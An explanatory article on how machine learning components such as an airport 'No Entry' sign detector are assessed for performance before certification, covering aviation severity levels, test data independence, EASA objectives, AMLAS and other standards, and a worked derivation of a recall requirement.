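# Performance assessment of machine learning components before certification

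## Why a learned component needs its own performance assessment

Assessing the performance of a machine learning component means finding out, before a product enters service, how often the component gives a wrong output in the conditions where people will use it. The component might pick out pedestrians in a car's camera image or mark a suspicious spot on a medical scan. The term *learned component* covers the model (a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples), the steps that prepare its input and process its output, and the software and hardware that run everything. The models considered here learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer, and their developers freeze them before use so that they don't keep learning in service.

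Engineers have long had methods for showing that a pump or an autopilot program is safe enough to fly, but these methods suit learned components badly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes an example, a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a part of the airport that it must not enter. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a "No Entry" sign. A simple rule then confirms a sign if enough of twelve consecutive results are positive, and a confirmed sign sets off an alert in the cockpit. The pilots still look out for signs themselves, so the detector matters mostly when something has distracted them.

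### Certification, and what severity decides

Certification is the formal acceptance by an authority or accredited body that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument in which the applicant makes claims about safety and supports them with evidence about either the product itself (such as test results) or the process that produced it. Aviation authorities certify a complete aircraft or engine, including its software, and nobody certifies the sign detector on its own.

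Certification works differently in other industries. The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from a mostly French group of manufacturers and researchers, notes that a new car model must conform as a whole to national and international rules, while carmakers adopt the main safety standard for its electronics voluntarily. In European rail, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before anyone applies for approval.

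In aviation, safety work starts by asking how bad it would be if a function failed. That severity determines the *development assurance level*, the grade of rigour that developers must apply, from A (strictest) to E. It also determines the *quantitative safety objective*, the highest acceptable average probability of the harmful event. The probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for large aeroplanes. The levels follow the scheme that Rushby describes, though a system's architecture can change the level that a particular part receives.

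| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Development assurance level | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | A | about 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | B | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant extra work for the crew, possible injuries | C | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew | D | about 10⁻³ or less |
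| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | no requirement |

Rushby gives one version of the arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion figure at the top. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates roughly ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure has stayed the same even though fleets have since grown well beyond 100 aircraft.

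A missing alert from the sign detector counts as minor because the pilots are the main protection, so its objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. This is a lenient requirement, and the FAA does not ask applicants to prove that they meet the number for minor failures. A detector that braked the aircraft with nobody monitoring it would presumably fall into a more severe category, for which applicants do have to prove that they meet the number.

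### Why hardware gets a failure rate and software does not

Hardware wears out and breaks at more or less random times. A manufacturer can run many copies of a power supply, count the failures and calculate a failure rate per hour. Safety analysts then enter these rates into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures make the function fail, and compare the result with the safety objective.

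Software doesn't wear out, so if a program does the wrong thing, somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and every copy will repeat it in the same circumstances. The FAA calls this an error, and says that errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing everything, but the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex one may be impossible or impractical. It lets applicants rely on disciplined development instead, with more discipline where a malfunction would do more harm. In practice this means documented requirements, reviews, tests that trace back to the requirements, and some checks by people independent of the developers. In reply to industry comments on a proposed rule change, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely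 improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as level A.

The table's last column lists failure rates, but the evidence for software is all about correctness, and developers of level A software produce more of it. Rushby found it odd that more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. He thought the question had received little attention, and suspected that the approach worked partly for reasons outside the guidelines, such as the industry's caution and its habit of learning from every accident. The puzzle is tolerable for conventional software because developers can at least aim for correctness, and a reviewer can check the code against a written requirement.

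### A fixed function that is sometimes wrong

Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes an image contain a "No Entry" sign, which is why the developer used machine learning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, describes a learned component's training examples as its specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. A team could follow every step of a level A process correctly and still produce a network that misses signs when the sun is low. There would be no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining the network on more low-sun images might well help, but some other errors would remain, and the team would not know what they were.

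The National Academies conclude that learned components have significant error rates, partly because cameras and other sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because the models are statistical. Delseny and colleagues argue that if a model's own uncertainty is far larger than the acceptable risk, more rigorous engineering around it does not help, and the system needs independent protection to catch the model's mistakes. If the uncertainty is far smaller than the acceptable risk, the existing standards are enough. In between, both matter. Finding out which case applies requires measuring the model.

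Process alone is therefore not enough. A model can have a failure rate, as hardware does, even though a frozen network does not break at random. Pai stresses that the network is deterministic because the same image always produces the same output, so the network is either always right or always wrong on that image. Delseny and colleagues call machine learning "fundamentally stochastic" and give this as a reason why current software standards don't cover it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the network's function is fixed but chance affects which examples the developer collected and which images the network receives at the airport.

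The second kind of chance is enough to define a probability. Let p(x) be the probability that input x turns up in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Then

failure probability per demand = the sum, over all inputs x, of e(x) · p(x)

where a *demand* is one use of the component. In words, add up the probabilities of the inputs on which the model errs.

As a made-up example, suppose the camera could only ever deliver four images, all containing a "No Entry" sign.

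| Image | Does the model find the sign? | Probability at airport 1 | Probability at airport 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Rain | yes | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Low sun behind the sign | no | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Sign half covered by snow | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

At airport 1 the failure probability is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The model errs on half of the possible images, but those images seldom occur there. At airport 2, where low sun and snow are more common, the same model has a failure probability of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its pattern of use, and it means little unless both are specified.

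The *operational design domain* is the specified range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the sign detector, this might be paved taxiways, in daylight and at dusk, at speeds up to 30 knots. The *operational profile* is how often each of those conditions occurs in real use, which is p(x) in the formula. Two hospitals can both be within the domain of a scan-reading model and still have very different profiles. The National Academies mention models that were trained at a university hospital and have higher error rates at hospitals that treat mostly veterans or rural patients.

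The formula works just as well for an ordinary program with a bug, since that program is also deterministic and the inputs that trigger the bug have some probability. But a programmer who finds a bug normally removes it, and a program with a known and permanent error rate of one in ten would never reach an authority. With a learned component, everyone expects errors to remain, and they are often common enough to count. Under current practice, fault trees contain only hardware failures, and Pai deliberately departs from this by including the sign detector's misses. The sum above justifies the departure because a fault tree needs a probability for each event, and the model's misses have one.

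The failure probability is nearly the same quantity as what machine learning researchers call the *generalisation error*, a model's expected error on new data from the conditions of use. If each wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and each right answer as 0, the expected error is the probability of a wrong answer. Pai uses this to show that the two quantities are equal for a yes-or-no classifier. Nobody can calculate the generalisation error exactly for images from a real camera, because there are far too many possible images and their probabilities are unknown, so the developer has to estimate it from a sample.

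### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model to the *training set* and use the *validation set* to make choices such as how large the network should be or when to stop training. They hold back the *test set* until the model is finished, then use it only to measure how well the model performs.

The test set is locked away so that the team can't use it to choose between networks, because the chosen network's score tends to be too high. Suppose a team builds twenty networks that each truly find 90% of signs, and tests them all on the same 100 images with signs. By luck, some will score 86% and some 94%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically score about 95%. A team that picks this network and reports 95% has calculated the score correctly but overstated the network's true performance. The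 National Academies go further and want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data for the checks.

Certification and machine learning use the word "validation" differently. The FAA uses *validate* to mean checking that the requirements are complete and correct, and *verify* to mean checking that the design meets them. Measuring a finished model on the test set is therefore mostly verification, and the validation set used in machine learning has little to do with either. An aviation engineer and a data scientist may mean different things by "validation results", so it helps to ask each of them what they mean.

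### Counting the errors

The sign detector can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a report of a sign where there is none, and a *false negative* is a missed sign. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a sign.

| | Sign in the image | No sign in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a sign | 180 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Model reports no sign | 20 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) |

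*Recall* is the share of real signs that the model finds, here 180 out of 200, or 0.90. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are right, here 180 out of 220, or about 0.82. The share of all answers that are right is higher, at 0.94, but it is less useful to a safety engineer, because a model that always answered "no sign" would be right on 80% of these images while missing every sign.

A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a car that misses a pedestrian may injure someone, while a false alarm makes it brake hard for no reason, which is bad but less so. They point out that the usual measures of error in training ignore this difference. A *performance requirement* is a metric together with the value that the component must reach on it. For the sign detector, recall is the natural metric because a miss leaves the crew unwarned. Pai arrives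 at a required recall of at least 0.9 per image. If the test images with signs match the operational profile, one minus recall estimates the failure probability per image.

Precision depends on how common signs are. Suppose the same model is given 1,000 images of which only 20 contain a sign, which may be nearer to what a taxiing aircraft's camera sees. The model finds 18 of the 20 and, as before, raises false alarms on 5% of the other images, which is 49 of 980. Recall is still 0.90, but precision drops to 18 out of 67, or about 0.27. A test set with many signs is useful for measuring recall, but it overstates precision if signs are rarer in operation.

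### Where the assessment falls

In the simplified development process that Delseny and colleagues set out, engineers first assess the safety of the whole system and derive the component's requirements from that assessment. The developer then selects data, trains the model, converts it to run on the product's hardware, verifies the component and integrates it into the system for further tests. Finally, the authority decides on the aircraft. Performance assessment should start before training, when the team sets the required values and puts the test data aside. The main measurement comes once the model is frozen. A developer may take it before the conversion, but then has to show that the result still holds afterwards. In practice the order is looser. Engineers revise the safety assessment until the system is finished, so a disappointing test result can lead them to change the architecture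 as well as the model.

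## What the assessment must show and what is done in it

By the end of the assessment, a developer should be able to show that the component meets its performance requirement on unseen data, and that there is good reason to expect the same in use. Sensor noise or bad weather should not affect the component more than the surrounding system can tolerate. All of this must still hold when the model runs on the product's own hardware.

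The most detailed public description of how to carry out the assessment is the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, published in 2024. It consists largely of numbered objectives for the *applicant*, the organisation that wants approval. Most come with "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's suggestions for meeting them. The paper is guidance, not law, and following it does not guarantee approval. EASA does not consider it definitive but can refer to it in individual certification projects until there are formal rules.

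### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw development as a V, with specification down the left side and the matching checks up the right. EASA draws it as a W for a learned component, because the component goes through both stages twice, once for the trained model and once for the *inference model*, the version converted to run on the product's hardware.

| Step | What goes in | What the applicant does | What comes out |
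|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements, safety assessment, conditions of use | Sets and reviews requirements for the component and its data (DA-02 to DA-07) | Performance requirement, operational design domain, data requirements |
| Data management | Data requirements and sources | Collects, labels, prepares, checks and splits the data (DM-01 to DM-07) | Training, validation and test sets |
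| Training | Training and validation sets | Chooses a model and acceptable levels for each metric, then trains (LM-01 to LM-07) | Trained model and training records |
| Verification of the trained model | Trained model, test set | Measures performance, stability and robustness (LM-08 to LM-14) | First set of test results |
| Implementation | Description of the trained model | Converts and optimises the model for the product's hardware (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Inference model |
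| Verification of the inference model | Inference model, test set | Measures again and integrates the model with the rest of the system (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Second set of test results |
| Final check | Records of all the steps above | Confirms that the data and tests were adequate and complete (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12) | Evidence for the authority |

EASA makes the applicant responsible for every step. The applicant may pay another company to label the images, but then has to specify how good the labels must be. The test results go back to the applicant's safety engineers, who can compare them with what the safety assessment assumed.

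After a disappointing test result, the team may collect more data or change the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set and make a new one necessary, because repeated adjustment inflates the score, just as picking the best of twenty networks does.

### Requirements and data

The applicant first sets out what the component must do (objective DA-02) and under what conditions (DA-03). For the sign detector, those conditions would include light, weather and taxi speed. EASA also expects parameters that matter only to the model's sensors, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration.

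The component's operational design domain can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. If the detector can't reach a recall of 0.9 in heavy snow, the applicant could exclude heavy snow from its domain. This makes the performance requirement easier to meet, but the aircraft will still taxi in snow, so something else has to protect it there. EASA also wants the component to monitor whether it is inside its domain. Under DA-07, experts in both the component and the system around it review the parameters and their ranges.

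Objective DA-04 covers data quality. Among other things, the applicant must be able to trace each item to its origin and must specify how people label it. Two of the requirements matter particularly for testing. *Completeness* means the data cover the whole domain, and *representativeness* means they follow the distribution of conditions in use. A test set with ten images of every possible condition could be complete without being representative, because clear daylight is much more common than snow. Its overall error rate would then be a poor estimate of the failure probability in operation.

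Before training, the applicant also records the performance it expects on each data set and the acceptable levels for stability and robustness (LM-02). EASA leaves these levels to the applicant because they depend on the use, but recording them early makes it harder to set them to fit the finished model's results.

### Claims about data the model has not seen

Objective LM-04 is short: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse the model could do in use than it did in development. EASA defines the gap as

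gap = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's error on its training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. A bound has the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

The gap between the training error and the expected error in use must be smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random selection of training data. For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a model with a training error of 2% would have an expected error below 7% in use, and the method used to reach this conclusion would give a wrong result for fewer than one in twenty training sets.

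Statistical learning theory offers ways to calculate such a bound before any testing. EASA gives this example:

gap < √( [d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of the complexity of a family of models. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the family can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more complex family.

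For a model family with a VC dimension of 100,000, which is modest for a neural network, and a million training images, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.55 at δ = 0.05. A model with a training error of 2% might therefore have an error of 57% in use. The team would need about 355 million images to reduce the gap to 0.05. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter bounds in the future.

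In the meantime, it suggests getting a bound from the test set instead. Once the team has frozen the model, the complexity of the family it came from no longer matters, because the test images played no part in choosing the model. The number of test images and how the team drew them still matter. But the applicant then needs a large test set as well as a large training set.

This advice fits awkwardly with objective LM-14, under which the applicant uses the test set to verify the bound it promised under LM-04. If the bound itself comes from the test set, the two objectives amount to a single measurement, with no earlier prediction to check. The measurement is no worse for this, but it means that the assessment of neural networks currently depends mostly on the test set.

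The applicant measures performance under LM-09, using the metrics it chose in the safety assessment. LM-10 adds tests against the individual requirements. If the detector must recognise signs from 30 metres away, some test cases have to check recognition at that distance, since a good average over all distances could hide a failure at 30 metres.

### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" for two things, one of which is a property of the learning algorithm (LM-11). The algorithm is stable if small changes in training don't lead to a very different model. An applicant could test this by removing some images, introducing a few wrong labels or starting from different random values, then training again and comparing the results. If recall varies between 0.85 and 0.95 across runs, the team can still measure the model it has, but it has reason to doubt that training again would produce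 an equally good one.

The *trained model* is stable (LM-12) if small disturbances in its input, such as sensor noise, don't change its output too much. The applicant has to check this across the whole operational design domain, including unusual conditions near its edges. The level of disturbance should be realistic for that domain.

*Robustness* concerns adverse conditions (LM-13). The tests include difficult cases inside the domain, such as fog or snow for a camera, and inputs from outside it. They also include "adversarial" cases, which testers construct to provoke wrong behaviour without deriving them from any written requirement. EASA considers mathematical proof promising here, but notes that current methods seem limited to checking the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

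Suppose the detector recognizes 60% of signs in the worst fog images the testers could find. Averaging this figure with the ordinary test result would be misleading, because the testers picked those images for their difficulty and not in proportion to how often such fog occurs. The figure is useful for finding weaknesses and deciding where the domain should end.

### Measuring again on the product's hardware

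Converting a model for an aircraft computer can change its outputs, for instance because the computer stores numbers with fewer digits. The applicant therefore measures performance on the test set again with the inference model (IMP-08) and repeats the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10). The applicant also has to show that the conversion hasn't harmed the properties the model was supposed to keep (IMP-06). If the applicant does the complete verification with the inference model on the target hardware, EASA no longer asks for a separate analysis of the differences between the training computer and that hardware.

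Testers then run the component on its intended hardware, and later as part of its subsystem, connected to its sensors. For the sign detector, the subsystem test would include the actual camera. A network that performs well on stored images might do worse with a live camera whose pictures are darker than those in the test set.

In the final check, the applicant reviews the data and the tests to confirm that they covered enough. EASA expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of domain parameters. For example, four parameters (light, weather, speed and type of taxiway) with three values each make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair of values. Those nine could still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, rain and high speed coincide. Covering all pairs also does not determine how many images each combination needs.

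### What must be independent

EASA's data objectives focus on keeping the training, validation and test sets separate. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two. EASA might tolerate some overlap where a failure would do little harm, and it expects stricter independence as the potential harm increases. Sharing no data points is only a minimum, because two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are separate data points, but a model trained on one will do well on the other.

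People can also compromise a test by knowing too much about it. EASA requires quality assurance with an appropriate level of independence (QA-01). It calls the last step before final requirements testing "verification of verification", and its *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, calls it "independent data and learning verification".

The University of York's method goes further in separating the people involved. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) guides developers in building a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and each contributes part of the argument as well as part of the work.

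Projects that follow AMLAS use three kinds of data. Developers use *development data* to build the model and *internal test data* to judge candidates before handing one over. They have no access to the *verification data*, which ideally are collected by other people, who look for realistic inputs that might make the model fail. The verifiers test the model on these data against each safety requirement, and use mathematical proof where practical. They record what they did in a log, including the measures that kept the verification data from the development team. The results then support a claim in the safety case that the model meets its safety requirements.

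AMLAS's verification data serve the same purpose as EASA's test set, while its internal test data remain a development tool. A reader who assumes that "test data" in a York document means what EASA means by it could easily confuse the two. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, which is separate guidance, has the same basic rule that test data must not overlap with learning data, and calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario.

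Developers who have spent a year on a network have a strong incentive to find reasons to exclude test images it gets wrong. A separate team of verifiers has less of that incentive, and it also protects against gradual tuning on the test data, which a check for duplicate images would not reveal. The National Academies' call for a second team with its own data, mentioned earlier, rests on a similar idea. Separate verifiers do cost more, and they may know less about the model than its developers. If they fill their data set with hard cases, its overall error rate no longer estimates the failure probability in use, so they also need to keep a representative sample.

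### From guidance to rules in aviation

When EASA announced its second Concept Paper, it said that rulemaking task RMT.0742 would turn the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. The first result was NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025.

The proposal keeps much of the Concept Paper's scope. It covers assistance to people (Level 1) and collaboration between people and AI (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). These levels describe how much the system does on its own and are unrelated to development assurance levels A to E. The sign detector would presumably belong to Level 1 because it only warns the pilots.

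The main change is in legal form. The Concept Paper offers guidance, while the proposal contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications, written in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements call for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without giving a number. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal sets general requirements for all of aviation instead of amending the rules for each sector. EASA's summary describes the proposal's aims but doesn't list changes to individual test objectives, so the objective numbers above are from the Concept Paper, and the proposal may not keep them.

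The proposal's wording is not yet final. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* gave its date as 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. Ryan described it as still to come, and EASA (2026) did not include it in a list of recent work for a conference held the same week as Ryan's report.

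In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper for comment. This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation that may run without a person present (EASA, 2026).

### The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983

Applicants usually meet an authority's objectives by following an industry standard that the authority accepts as a way to comply. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019, with members from industry, authorities and universities. The committee is writing a single standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE.

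*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting in August 2025, outlines the seventh draft of the standard of the same name. The standard would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants could use it only up to development assurance level C, or the corresponding level for air traffic systems, and not where the safety assessment calls for level A or B. The committee presents this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The sign detector would qualify, since a missing alert is a minor failure, but a version that braked the aircraft on its own might not.

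The presentation gives principles for verification more than procedures. System-level requirements determine the performance and data quality that the component must reach. The objectives the applicant must meet and the records it must produce depend on the safety effect of a failure. The committee equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. It also treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". These two ideas are compatible if "correct" means that the model has reached its threshold. A sign detector with a required recall of 0.9 could then be correct while missing one image in ten, which is not what "correct" usually means for conventional software.

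In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. The June target seems to have slipped. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's undated web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Neither EUROCAE nor SAE appears to have announced its publication by early October 2026.

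### Cars, medical devices and general audits

The car industry has a comparable document in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends two existing safety approaches to AI, one for electronic faults and one for functions that cause danger without any fault, for example because a camera's images are not clear enough. A missed pedestrian is often a problem of the second kind. As in aviation, the manufacturer derives requirements for the learned component from the safety of the whole vehicle, manages its data with those requirements in mind and gathers test results for a safety argument. Unlike in aviation, the manufacturer does not need an authority's agreement to use this particular document.

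For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses statistics more directly. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results for relevant patient groups, with the statistical uncertainty. For example, a scan-reading model might have a recall of 0.92 overall but only 0.80 for patients with dense breast tissue, and the FDA would want to see both figures. The requirement is usually based on a clinical claim, such as helping radiologists find more tumours, rather than on an acceptable number of failures per hour. Some devices therefore need a study of how doctors perform with the device, as well as a test of the model alone.

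TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies products, has an audit catalogue for learned components in general. The core of the audit is a statistical test of performance. The applicant must define the application domain in statistical terms and set minimum performance requirements according to risk. The component must then pass a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from that domain. The auditors also look at the development team's competence, how it gathered data and the plans for monitoring.

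An applicant must know how often the conditions in its domain occur to draw a proper sample from them. Drawing such a sample may be easy for a camera on a production line, but for a car that has to work on every road in a country, even defining the distribution of conditions is difficult.

### Who chooses the confidence level and the number of tests

The *confidence level* is how often a statistical method would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole test with new samples. Suppose two applicants report that their sign detectors found 92% of signs, one in a test on 100 images and the other in a test on 2,000. At 95% confidence, the first applicant can only claim a recall of at least about 0.86, while the second can claim at least about 0.91. If the required recall is 0.9, only the second has shown that its detector meets the requirement. Yet both have evaluated the model on the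 test set and documented the result, as LM-09 calls for.

| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Confidence level and sample size |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Applicant chooses both, and the symbols ε and δ in the bounds have no set values |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments | No figure in EASA's summary, final text open |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No figure in the August 2025 presentation |
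| AMLAS | Published method, voluntary | Developer chooses and justifies the choice in the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, voluntary | Manufacturer chooses and justifies |
| FDA draft guidance | Draft of January 2025, not binding | Applicant justifies the sample size and reports the uncertainty |
| TÜV Austria catalogue | In use for voluntary audits | Requires a statistical test, with no universal figure in its core requirements |

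A fixed minimum sample of, say, 1,000 images would be larger than necessary for some components and too small for others. The necessary size depends on the component's importance and on how close the model comes to its threshold. A test that suits a detector of minor importance would be far too small for one that controls the brakes.

But an authority could fix the confidence level and leave the sample size open, or link the confidence level to the severity of a failure, as aviation already does with acceptable failure probabilities. Without such a rule, an applicant can make a weak result look sufficient by choosing a lower confidence level or by reporting the 92% with no bound, and the authority has to object case by case. An applicant can avoid this dispute by agreeing the confidence level and sample size with the authority before anyone opens the test set.

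## From a safety objective to a performance requirement

The sign detector has to reach a recall of 0.9, which Pai derives from the safety objective for the whole alerting system. He starts with the share of acceptable failures allotted to the detector, then calculates how often the network can miss a sign in a single image without exceeding that share. The braking system comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). Pai corrected parts of their safety analysis and used a different probability model, which led to a stricter requirement.

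### Sharing out the acceptable failures

In a fault tree, engineers add the probabilities of the causes when any one of them can produce the unwanted event on its own. This is accurate enough if the probabilities are all small. When the event requires several causes at once, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided that the causes are independent.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give an example of the second kind of calculation in their guide to safety arguments for autonomous systems. If two cameras have detectors that each have a recall of 0.85 and fail independently, both would miss a vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). The developer would need test results to show that the failures are independent, and whether they are could change with the weather or the time of day.

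The braking system's only camera sends images through pre-processing, the network and the confirmation rule to a braking controller, which triggers the alert through the aircraft's flight warning system. A failure anywhere along this chain can stop the alert, so the allowed probability of failure must be divided among all the parts. Pai regards this single chain as the weakest possible arrangement, and therefore a cautious starting point for the requirements.

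The objective for a malfunctioning alert is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ per flight for the example's average flight of four hours. The safety assessment allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to signs that the detector fails to confirm. An aircraft encounters two "No Entry" signs on an average flight, so the limit for each encounter is half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit "per taxi operation", but the halving makes it easiest to read as a limit per encounter.

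The original analysis listed only one malfunction, an alert that sounds without reason. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai considers this a mistake, because the system can be working normally and still give no warning when the network overlooks a sign. In his corrected fault tree, missing and unnecessary alerts are both malfunctions. He also moves the confirmation rule from the braking controller to the learned component, since the rule only interprets the network's output.

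These corrections don't change the 2 in 10,000, because Pai kept the original budgets to make the results comparable. But an engineer who classifies missed signs as "loss of function" might look for power failures and broken displays and overlook the network. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues used safety assessments at several levels of a learned runway alignment system to find such failures, which come from the nature of machine learning.

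The budget also depends on how the aircraft uses the detector's output. In a case study of a similar runway sign classifier, the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics assigns development assurance level D if the classifier only announces signs to the pilot. The level rises to C if the system can make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and to A or B if an uncrewed aircraft relies on it to move around the airport by itself. All three versions can use the same type of neural network, so the network alone does not determine the requirement.

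### From one encounter to one image

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second, and has to detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react uses up 46 of those metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. This leaves the detector about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Pai reuses a window of twelve images from the original study, which would mean about ten images per second.

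The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Confirmation therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses in different images are independent, which Pai accepts is untrue of consecutive video images, the number of misses follows a *binomial distribution*. This is the same distribution that gives the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly i misses is

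C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the misses. The probability that the component fails to confirm the sign is the sum of this expression for i = 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. With p = 0.1, the sum looks like this:

| Misses out of 12 | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
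| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | less than 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A network that misses one sign image in ten would thus fail to give a confirmation in about 5 of every 100,000 encounters, a quarter of the limit of 2 in 10,000. The failure probability reaches that limit when p is about 0.124. At p = 0.2 the component would fail in about 39 of every 10,000 encounters, so doubling the miss probability from 0.1 to 0.2 makes failure nearly eighty times as likely.

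Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. This is a judgement, since any value up to 0.124 would satisfy the budget. The lower value leaves a margin for a network that performs slightly worse in use than in the test, and he uses half of that margin to calculate that the test needs more than 26,000 independent images. It also helps at airports with more signs. At 0.1, which gives 5 failures in 100,000 encounters, an aircraft could pass seven signs per flight without using up the 4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with only two at 0.124.

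He writes ten requirements in all, several of which are the same requirement stated in terms of success instead of failure. In substance they are:

| What the requirement applies to | Required value |
|---|---|
| Whole component | Fails to confirm a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Confirmation rule | Confirms with 6 or more detections out of 12, rejects with 7 or more misses |
| Network, expected error in use | At most 0.124 |
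| Network, result on the test set | Miss rate of at most 0.1, so recall of at least 0.9 |
| Network, share of misses within one window | At most 0.187 |

The last value, 0.187, does not fit with the others. A network with a miss probability of 0.1 misses an average of 1.2 images out of twelve, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Pai adds the mean and standard deviation and divides by twelve to get 0.187. Three misses in a window would exceed this limit, although the confirmation rule allows six. By the same binomial model, a network that just meets the other requirements would have three or more misses in about one encounter in nine. The 0.187 might be a reasonable warning level for engineers who monitor the detector, but as a limit on every window it would reject a network that is good enough.

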